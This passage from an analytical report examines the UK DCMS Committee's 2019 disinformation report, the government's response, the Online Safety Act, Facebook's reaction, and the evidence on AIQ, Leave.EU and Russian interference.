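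The committee's proposal that privacy law should also cover the models used to make inferences about people withstands the criticism. A company can delete everything it has inferred about one voter but keep the model and use it to make the same inferences about others. It is less clear whether privacy law is the right tool for this, and the committee only asked the government to study the idea.

Second, the DCMS Committee wanted full disclosure of the targeting behind online political adverts, so that people could find out why a campaign had chosen them. It also wanted campaign accounts to have a separate category for digital spending.

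### The government's answer in May 2019

The UK government published its *Online Harms White Paper* (2019), a statement of proposed legislation, on 8 April, seven weeks after the committee's report and before replying to it. Ministers proposed a statutory duty of care requiring companies to take responsibility for their users' safety and tackle harm on their services. A regulator would write codes of practice explaining how to meet the duty, and a company that used another method would have to show that it worked at least as well.

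The DCMS Committee published the government's response, HC 2184, on 9 May. Legal summaries of it include RPC's *Government response to DCMS report on disinformation and fake news* (2019), SCL's *Government publishes response to Committee report on Disinformation* (2019) and Wiggin's *DCMS Select Committee publishes Government’s Response to its final report on Disinformation*. The government referred the committee on many points to the White Paper, which sets out the government's position on the levy.

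| Proposal | Answer | Reason or alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Independent regulator | Accepted | Self-regulation was insufficient |
| Large fines | Accepted | Part of the regulator's enforcement powers |
| Legal responsibility for harmful and illegal content | Accepted in another form | Duty of care and codes of practice |
| New category of company | Refused | A new label would not improve how companies manage risk |
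| Regulator to take up individual complaints | Refused | White Paper considered "super complaints" from designated bodies |
| Levy | Deferred | "Fees, charges or a levy" all remained possible |
| Audit of social media advertising | Accepted | Ministers encouraged the CMA to investigate, but left the decision to it |
| Labels on online political adverts | Accepted, details deferred | Digital imprints, with technical proposals to follow |

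The government also refused to review technology companies' effect on democracy and the laws protecting elections, or to order an investigation of Facebook. Collins said that it had accepted most of the recommendations on regulating social media, which is fair as a count, but it had rejected the legal change that the scheme began with. Its reason was sensible, because liability for individual posts encourages a company to deal with each post as it comes up, whereas a duty of care is meant to make it examine why its service keeps spreading such posts.

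White had suggested something similar. In paragraph 32, the committee quotes her saying that a regulator could judge whether companies had suitable "systems and processes" and whether the country "could be satisfied of a duty of care". The committee did not base its recommendations on this idea.

### What became law

The Online Safety Act, which made Ofcom the regulator, received royal assent in October 2023, more than four years after the White Paper. Services must assess the risk of illegal content and take proportionate steps against it. Those that children are likely to use must also protect them from specified kinds of lawful but harmful material. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of a company's qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ten per cent of Facebook's $40 billion revenue in 2017 would have been $4 billion, compared with the ICO's £500,000 fine.

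Several of the committee's ideas appear in the Act in some form. Ofcom can demand information, including about algorithms, and can audit companies. It does not settle individual complaints, but certain organisations can bring super-complaints about wider problems. Ofcom recovers its costs through fees on providers whose qualifying worldwide revenue reaches £250 million, which is close to the Financial Conduct Authority model. The committee also wanted a technology levy to pay for teaching people how to judge what they read online, but the government later ruled this out, according to Wiggin's *Media Literacy*.

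The greatest difference is in the treatment of lawful content. In the White Paper, the UK Government covered some harmful material that was not criminal, including disinformation, but promised that the regulator would not police "truth and accuracy". According to an analysis on the LSE media policy blog, a regulator was unlikely to be able to tackle disinformation without judging what was true. In the later draft Bill, the government proposed a weaker approach for adults, in which the biggest platforms would state what lawful misinformation they allowed and apply those rules consistently. In November 2022 ministers dropped the proposed duties on content that was legal but harmful to adults. The largest services must instead enforce their own terms and offer adults tools to filter certain kinds of content.

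Under the Act, the post about the herbal tea would probably stay up unless Facebook's own rules banned it. Ofcom could not fine Facebook merely because the claim was false and dangerous. If Facebook did remove the post, the author could complain to the company, a protection missing from the committee's scheme. The Act would treat the post differently if the author knew the claim was false and meant to cause "non-trivial" psychological or physical harm, which is an offence. Foreign interference is also among the illegal content that platforms must tackle, so the Act covers some disinformation but very little misinformation.

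That gap became a political issue after the murder of three girls in Southport in July 2024, when false claims about the attacker spread online and riots followed. In July 2025 the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published *Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms* (2025), which concluded that the law had "major holes" and was "already out of date", particularly on generative AI. According to Wiggin's summary, the MPs wanted Ofcom to be able to fine platforms that did too little about significant harm, and wanted to treat platforms as publishers. They also wanted companies to assess and report on the risks of legal but harmful content, which revived part of what ministers had removed in 2022. *An Urgent Call for Action* (2025), by the fact-checking charity Full Fact, also argued that the Act did not go far enough.

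The free-expression objection also persisted. Big Brother Watch's *Science Innovation and Tech Committee submission on algorithms and misinformation* (2025) warned that laws against misinformation would be "open to political exploitation". The government and Ofcom replied to the MPs in October 2025. According to Digital Watch's *UK committee urges stronger online safety protections*, the committee later complained that ministers had accepted almost all of its conclusions but rejected almost all of its recommendations. Lewis Silkin's *Online safety, generative AI and misinformation* (2026) reports that the committee pressed ministers again that year and that the government was still resisting in May.

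Ofcom's early enforcement followed the Act's priorities. In October 2025 it fined the message board 4chan £20,000 for failing to answer requests for information, and in December it fined the pornography company AVS Group £1 million over age checks. In January 2026 it opened an investigation into X over sexualised images made with the chatbot Grok, and neither this investigation nor the two fines depended on whether a political claim was true.

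Political adverts were regulated separately, under the Elections Act 2022. It requires paid digital political adverts to carry an imprint identifying who is behind them, and extends the requirement to some unpaid material from parties, candidates and other campaigners. The rules took effect in November 2023. One cause of the delay was that an imprint needs an address, and ministers were trying to spare politicians from publishing their home addresses, according to the government reply printed in the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *The Online Harms White Paper* (2019). An imprint doesn't show voters why they received an advert, so the committee's request for disclosure of targeting went unmet.

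### How much of this the committee caused

The scheme clearly resembles the Act. Collins said the inquiry had provided "much of the evidence" for the White Paper, according to the News Media Association's *Collins*. The government called the inquiry an "invaluable" contribution and wrote that the White Paper reflected the committee's recommendations.

But ministers were already drafting the White Paper when the committee reported, and the duty of care had other advocates. Lorna Woods and Perrin (2019) had been developing their proposal with the Carnegie UK Trust since 2018, and set it out in *Online harm reduction a statutory duty of care and regulator*. According to Pinsent Masons, the trust had promoted the idea to a House of Lords committee, and the Telegraph had campaigned for it. According to Lewis Silkin, the DCMS Committee nevertheless welcomed the duty of care in July 2019 as one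 of its own recommendations. The paragraphs on the Code of Ethics in the committee's report do not propose a duty of care.

A joint committee of MPs and peers examined the draft Bill in 2021, and the UK Government later stated that it had incorporated 66 of the committee's recommendations. Collins chaired that committee too, and in 2022 he served briefly as the minister responsible for the Bill. The influence of Collins and the joint committee on the Act is therefore better documented than that of the February 2019 report, which probably helped build support for a regulator that the government was already inclined to create.

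## Reactions to the report and the dispute over its election findings

### Facebook's answer

Facebook's UK public policy manager, Karim Palant, replied on 18 February 2019, the day the report came out. According to CNN (2019), the company denied breaching data protection or competition law. The BBC's *Facebook needs regulation as Zuckerberg 'fails'* quotes it as saying that it had answered more than 700 questions and that four of its most senior executives had given evidence. But the committee had complained about the quality of the answers, which the number of answers does not address. Collins said Facebook had often "deliberately sought to frustrate our work", and that Zuckerberg was accountable to billions of users even if he did not think he was accountable to Parliament.

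Palant said Facebook was "not the same company" as a year earlier, as Sandle (2019) reported for Reuters. It had tripled the team protecting users from bad content to 30,000 people and had invested in machine learning to detect abuse. Political advertisers now had to be authorised and state who was paying, and anyone could look up their adverts in an online archive for seven years. Palant claimed that "no other channel for political advertising is as transparent".

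The DCMS Committee had already given two reasons to doubt that boast. It noted in paragraph 222 that nobody could look up political adverts that had run before 16 October 2018. It also reported, in paragraphs 226 and 227, that Facebook had blocked the tools that Who Targets Me?, ProPublica and Mozilla used to examine its advertising. This shut out people who could have checked the archive that Facebook offered the public. Who Targets Me? had a browser extension that recorded the adverts its users saw and shared the data with researchers and journalists. (Paragraph 227 dates the block to January 2014, three years before Who Targets Me? existed, so it presumably means 2019.)

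Palant said Facebook was "open to meaningful regulation" and supported the committee's call to reform electoral law. Meyer (2019), in *Deemed a ‘Digital Gangster’ by the U.K*, adds that Facebook supported privacy legislation holding companies to high standards in their use of data. In these remarks, Facebook did not accept the code of ethics, the levy or legal liability for users' posts.

Zuckerberg went further in a Washington Post article on 30 March, asking governments for new rules on harmful content, elections, privacy and the right to move data between services. He also suggested that outside bodies could set standards for harmful content. This brought him closer to the committee's proposal for a regulator, but not to its proposals on liability. In a letter to the government later that year, Facebook (2019) agreed with the committee that digital campaigning needed new rules, but said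 it should not be the one to judge whether politicians were telling the truth.

Other early reactions were warmer. Tom Watson, Labour's deputy leader, wanted a regulator with tough powers to curb "the worst excesses of surveillance capitalism", according to CJR's *British Parliament takes aim at Facebook’s ‘digital gangsters’* (2019). Jason Kint, who ran Digital Content Next, a trade body for publishers that competed with Facebook for advertising, highlighted the evidence that at least three senior Facebook managers had known about the Cambridge Analytica breach before December 2015. In Open Knowledge International's *Comment on MP's Facebook report* (2019), its chief executive, Catherine Stihler, called for "serious consideration" of the report.

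### Mainstream Network

Facebook soon had practical difficulty keeping its promises about political adverts. During 2018 an anonymous website called Mainstream Network had paid for Facebook adverts against the "Chequers deal", Theresa May's plan for relations with the EU after Brexit. 89up, an agency the committee had commissioned to do research, estimated that the site had spent £257,000 in just over ten months and reached 10.9 million users.

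Clicking on an advert opened a page with a ready-made email to the user's MP. The page blind-copied the email to Mainstream Network, so the site collected the email address of everyone who sent it. It could then have uploaded those addresses to Facebook to target the same people with more adverts.

At the November 2018 hearing, Richard Allan told MPs that Facebook would know whose account Mainstream Network was and would give the information to a body that could legally require it. The committee wrote in paragraph 222 that he had also promised to tell MPs where Mainstream Network came from, and that his failure to do so was "another example of Facebook's bad faith". Allan (2019) replied on 4 March in *Letter from Richard Allan, Facebook, to the Chair, re Mainstream Network*. The next day Collins said at an event in London that the public still did not know who was responsible. According to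 Business Insider (2019), he said Facebook had told him it had given the details to the ICO in confidence. Collins argued that there was "a strong public interest" in the answer, as quoted in The Week's *Facebook no-deal ads secretly run by Lynton Crosby firm*.

On 3 April the Guardian reported, citing leaked documents, that employees of CTF Partners, the lobbying company of the political strategist Lynton Crosby, were overseeing Mainstream Network, Britain's Future and other groups (Waterson, 2019, *Facebook Brexit ads secretly run by staff of Lynton Crosby firm*). The groups looked like separate grassroots campaigns but shared an administrator, and had spent as much as £1 million. When the newspaper wrote about CTF's wider Facebook operations that August, the company declined to discuss its clients or methods. It said it worked within the law and that the Guardian was relying on "false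 or distorted facts" (Waterson, 2019, *Revealed*).

*The Work of the Information Commissioner's Office* (Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Sub-Committee on Disinformation, 2019) records the early results that the ICO gave MPs on 23 April. The ICO had identified about 1,000 adverts, which had drawn about a million clicks. The DCMS Committee had called Mainstream Network "sophisticated", but Elizabeth Denham described the campaign as "relatively unsophisticated" because it had used Facebook's ordinary tools to choose its audience by age and postcode. She confirmed that the adverts had email harvesting built in.

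Collins concluded from the same hearing that Facebook's transparency tool was itself misleading, because it named one person as responsible for a campaign that several people might be running and paying for. For example, Britain's Future, whose public face was the scriptwriter Tim Dawson, spent £31,000 in one week in January 2019, making it the biggest political advertiser on Facebook in the UK that week. Privacy International's *Brexit campaign groups top UK political advertising spending* notes that the sources of such money remained obscure under the new rules. Denham accepted that Facebook could not easily see who was behind an ad buyer, and said this was a reason not to rely on a company's voluntary tool.

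The committee was right that the adverts hid who was behind them and collected voters' details. It is less clear whether anyone broke data protection law, because the main text of Denham's October 2020 letter closing the wider investigation gives no outcome on Mainstream Network. The committee's example could also leave a lopsided impression of the Brexit campaigns on Facebook. Politico found that anti-Brexit groups outspent their rivals there by a third between October 2018 and late April 2019, according to NYU Tandon School of Engineering's *Anti-Brexit groups outspent rivals on Facebook by a third* (2019).

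### What the press made of the report

American outlets tended to lead with lawbreaking. CNN opened with the accusations that Facebook had broken privacy and competition law and that Zuckerberg had shown "contempt". The Associated Press story *‘Digital gangsters’: UK wants tougher rules for Facebook* (2019) began with the same accusations and added that Facebook had broken laws "in the United Kingdom", although paragraph 136 of the report does not specify which country's laws it means. The BBC led with the need for stricter regulation and Zuckerberg's failure to show leadership, as did Casalicchio's *MPs blast Facebook boss Mark Zuckerberg and call for tough regulation*. But AFP's *Facebook 'digital gangsters' violated privacy laws*, filed from London, also put lawbreaking first.

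Much of the report went almost unnoticed. The committee spent 45 paragraphs on AIQ, the Canadian company that had advertised for Vote Leave. The BBC gave AIQ part of one sentence, and CNN did not mention it. Neither reported the allegations about Arron Banks, the main funder of the Leave.EU campaign, or the chapter on SCL's work in foreign elections.

The BBC's coverage included one of the report's weakest pieces of evidence about Russia. In paragraph 238, the committee noted that over 63% of views of the government's response to its interim report came from abroad, more than half of them from Russia, and took this as proof of a "very clear interest from Russia". But the web page had only 1,290 unique views by the end of November 2018, so probably around 400 came from Russia. Those views could have come from officials, journalists, students or automated programs.

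Several outlets also wrongly attributed the report to the government. *Government brands Facebook 'digital gangsters' in damning report on fake news* (Glenday, 2019) called it "a new government report", and bit-tech (2019) attributed it to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, which is easy to confuse with the committee because they share a name and an abbreviation. Readers would have thought that ministers were accusing Facebook of deliberate lawbreaking and accepting that Russia had influenced British votes. Ministers had done neither, and the committee was criticising them over Russia.

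CJR correctly described the committee as "a legislative oversight mechanism, not an arm of the British government". Its writer, Jon Allsop, also thought the inquiry was more a "time capsule" than a grenade. It began in 2017, when people worried about invented news stories, and ended when they were angrier about what companies did with their data. That explains why a report with "disinformation" in its title covers API access at such length. Nieman Lab's *It's time for a "radical shift in the balance of power"* (2019) criticised a proposal that few others noticed. The committee wanted people to learn techniques for slowing down online, so that they would think before posting, but did not say what the techniques were.

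### AIQ and Cambridge Analytica

AIQ placed adverts worth £2.9 million for Vote Leave, £625,000 for the youth campaign BeLeave, £100,000 for Veterans for Britain and £32,000 for the Democratic Unionist Party (DUP). It had worked for SCL, Cambridge Analytica's parent group, which provided about 80% of AIQ's revenue from 2013 to mid-2015. The committee wanted to know whether AIQ had used Cambridge Analytica's methods or Facebook data in the referendum campaign.

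Its main evidence came from Chris Vickery, a researcher who looks for exposed data. He had found more than 113,000 AIQ files on an insecure website. The files included software that AIQ had built for SCL, and logs showing that AIQ had imported personality scores for American voters from Cambridge Analytica. The ICO also found that SCL had paid Facebook about $270,000 in October 2014 for an AIQ advertising account, and that an SCL employee was listed as a contact for at least one such account. In paragraphs 166 and 192, the DCMS Committee concluded that the relationship was closer than a normal contractual one.

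AIQ's lawyers replied that it was "not an associated company" of SCL or Cambridge Analytica, was wholly Canadian-owned and had only written software for SCL. The ICO's November 2018 report found "a permeability" between the companies beyond what one would normally expect, but no evidence that AIQ was anything other than a separate legal entity. The committee was therefore right that AIQ and SCL had worked closely together, but it had not shown that SCL controlled AIQ.

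The committee went further in paragraph 175, reasoning that AIQ had used Aleksandr Kogan's data in America and that this data included UK citizens, so "the question arises" whether AIQ had used it in the referendum. Facebook had found that some data in AIQ's campaign audiences matched Kogan's, which its chief technical officer put down to "effectively random chance". Two large sets of Facebook users are likely to overlap anyway, so a match does not show that one came from the other. The committee showed only that AIQ might have been able to use the data.

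Denham addressed these suspicions on 2 October 2020, in the Information Commissioner's Office's *ICO investigation into use of personal information and political influence* (2020). Her staff had examined 42 laptops and computers, 31 servers and over 300,000 documents. She found no further evidence to change her view that Cambridge Analytica had not been involved in the referendum campaign, beyond early enquiries about data from the UK Independence Party (UKIP). She also did not find that AIQ had shared personal data between its four clients. Facebook had at first reported three audiences that both Vote Leave and BeLeave had used for targeting. AIQ explained that a junior employee had set them up by mistake and that it had corrected this the next day, before any targeted adverts went out.

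The committee correctly stated in paragraph 170 that AIQ had handled UK citizens' data for the referendum. Denham confirmed that Vote Leave had supplied such data. Some of Vote Leave's data came from a competition offering £50 million to anyone who correctly predicted the results of the 2016 European football championship. Entrants gave their contact details and said how they intended to vote, and AIQ processed the entries. AIQ also used data from Vote Leave to build lookalike audiences on Facebook, according to Denham's letter.

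Ian Lucas, who had sat on the committee as a Labour MP, thought Denham had been too lenient with AIQ. Lucas (2020), in *Brexit Spin Masters Jump on Unconvincing Cambridge Analytica Conclusions*, complained that she had accepted the company's word about its mistake and its policy of keeping clients' data separate. He also quoted the Canadian privacy regulator's finding that there was "not adequate consent" for AIQ to pass Vote Leave's data to Facebook for targeting. Denham did not say whether she agreed. In her letter, she said only that she had identified no significant breaches on either side of the referendum that met the threshold for formal action, which is not a finding that everyone had complied.

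Lucas had taken part in the inquiry he was defending. His objection about consent is stronger than his claim that no informed person had ever alleged a link between Cambridge Analytica and the Leave campaigns, since his own committee had asked in its report whether Kogan's data had been used in the referendum. At a later parliamentary hearing, Kevin Brennan MP raised new material from Brittany Kaiser that might cast doubt on Denham's conclusions. Denham had also told MPs that her office had not investigated why four campaigns chose the same Canadian firm.

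### Leave.EU and Arron Banks

The committee's criticism of Leave.EU's data handling is better supported. When MPs asked Banks whether staff from his insurance company, Eldon, had also worked on the campaign, he called the allegation "a flat lie". The ICO found that Eldon and Leave.EU shared at least three directors as well as employees and projects. In February 2019 it fined Leave.EU £45,000 and Eldon £60,000 over marketing emails. It fined Leave.EU another £15,000 for sending a newsletter to almost 300,000 addresses belonging to Eldon's customers. A tribunal dismissed the companies' appeals, but by October 2020 they had appealed to a higher tribunal.

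These fines are less relevant to the referendum than their place in the report suggests. Paragraph 142 describes over a million emails from 2017 and another 49,000 from August 2016, all sent after the vote. They used Leave.EU's list of supporters to advertise Eldon's GoSkippy insurance. Only the newsletter clearly took the campaign's message to insurance customers.

The more serious suspicion concerned the source of Banks's money. He had reportedly given £8.4 million to the Leave side, the largest political donation in British history, and the committee asked the authorities to check that none of it came from abroad. On 1 November 2018 the Electoral Commission referred Banks, Leave.EU and others to the National Crime Agency (NCA) because it suspected that Banks was not the true source of £8 million in payments. In paragraph 266 the committee welcomed the referral without saying that Banks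 was guilty.

The NCA announced in September 2019 that it had found no evidence of any crime under electoral or company law in the matters referred to it. Banks had borrowed money from a company he owned on the Isle of Man, as he was entitled to do, so the suspicion of an illegal donation was not upheld. But the Electoral Commission was concerned that the law apparently allowed overseas money into British politics in this way. That concern supports the committee's call in paragraph 267 to review the rules. The NCA's announcement did not settle the report's separate complaint that Banks and his colleague Andy Wigmore had misled MPs about how many times they had met Russian embassy staff.

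Nobody outside the Electoral Commission could check the committee's allegation about another donation. The Constitutional Research Council, a little-known group based in Scotland, had given the DUP £435,000, most of which the party spent on referendum advertising. The law kept details of Northern Irish donations made before July 2017 secret. In paragraph 233 the committee wrote that the group had "deliberately and knowingly" exploited this loophole to avoid naming its source. The committee had no direct evidence of that intention, and the Electoral Commission had told it that the donors were permissible. Its demand to lift the secrecy, however, did not depend on proving anyone's motive.

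### Russia and the meaning of "successful"

The DCMS Committee disagreed with the government about Russia. Ministers had said in October 2018 that they had seen no evidence of "successful" use of disinformation by foreign states to influence British democratic processes. Jeremy Wright, the culture secretary, said that Russia had tried, but that nothing persuaded him it had had "a material impact" on how people voted. The committee objected in paragraph 242 that success was impossible to define in retrospect, and it thought an attempt was serious enough to investigate even if it had failed.

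The objection is a good one, because a voter who read a misleading article may have chosen Leave for other reasons, and nobody can rerun the referendum without the article. A lack of evidence that interference succeeded is therefore weak evidence that it failed, especially if nobody has looked. But the same difficulty applies to the committee's own claim that "strong evidence" pointed to hostile states "influencing" democratic processes, since much of what it cites is evidence only of attempts. One study concerned accounts that had questioned the result of the 2014 Scottish independence referendum, and its author could not determine whether Russia was running them.

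The committee cited figures from 89up, which had counted 261 widely shared articles with a clear anti-EU bias from Russian state media, mainly RT and Sputnik. According to 89up, these articles had 134 million "potential impressions" on social media, compared with 33 million for content from Vote Leave's website and 11 million for content from Leave.EU's.

A potential impression is a chance for a post to appear in front of someone. If an account with 10,000 followers shares an article, that normally counts as 10,000 potential impressions, even if 300 of them see the post and 20 read the article. If a second account with the same followers shares it, the total becomes 20,000, even though the potential audience is the same. The UK had about 46.5 million registered voters in 2016, so 134 million cannot be a count of British voters. It can include people abroad, repeated exposures, automated accounts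 and readers who had already made up their minds. The comparison with the Leave campaigns is also misleading, because it covers content shared from their websites but leaves out the millions of pounds' worth of adverts that AIQ placed. The figure shows that Russian state media were publishing popular material against the EU, but it does not show that this material changed any votes.

The committee was also too quick to accuse a witness. Simon Milner of Facebook had told MPs in February 2018 that no investigative journalism had suggested there was a lot of foreign-funded campaigning in recent British votes. In paragraph 252 the committee decided that he had misled it, mainly because the New York Times had since reported that Facebook knew about Russian activity in the 2016 American election. The committee reasonably suspected that Facebook had been slow to disclose what it knew, but evidence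 about America does not show that Milner's answer about Britain was false. Denham had referred signs that Kogan's data had been accessed from Russia to the NCA, because they were outside her powers. She later reported that Cambridge Analytica's servers contained no further evidence of Russian involvement.

In paragraph 273 the committee asked for an independent investigation into foreign influence on the 2014 and 2016 referendums and the 2017 general election. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC), which oversees the intelligence agencies and can see secret material, came to a similar view in its report on Russia. That report was not published until July 2020, after the December 2019 general election, and Lucas also criticised the delay. The ISC found that the government had not seen evidence of successful interference in the EU referendum and had not properly looked for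 it. The ISC did not conclude that Russia had affected the result, and considered the effect of any attempt difficult or impossible to measure. But it asked the intelligence agencies to assess what Russia had tried to do and to publish a summary. On the day the report was published, the government replied that a retrospective assessment was unnecessary.
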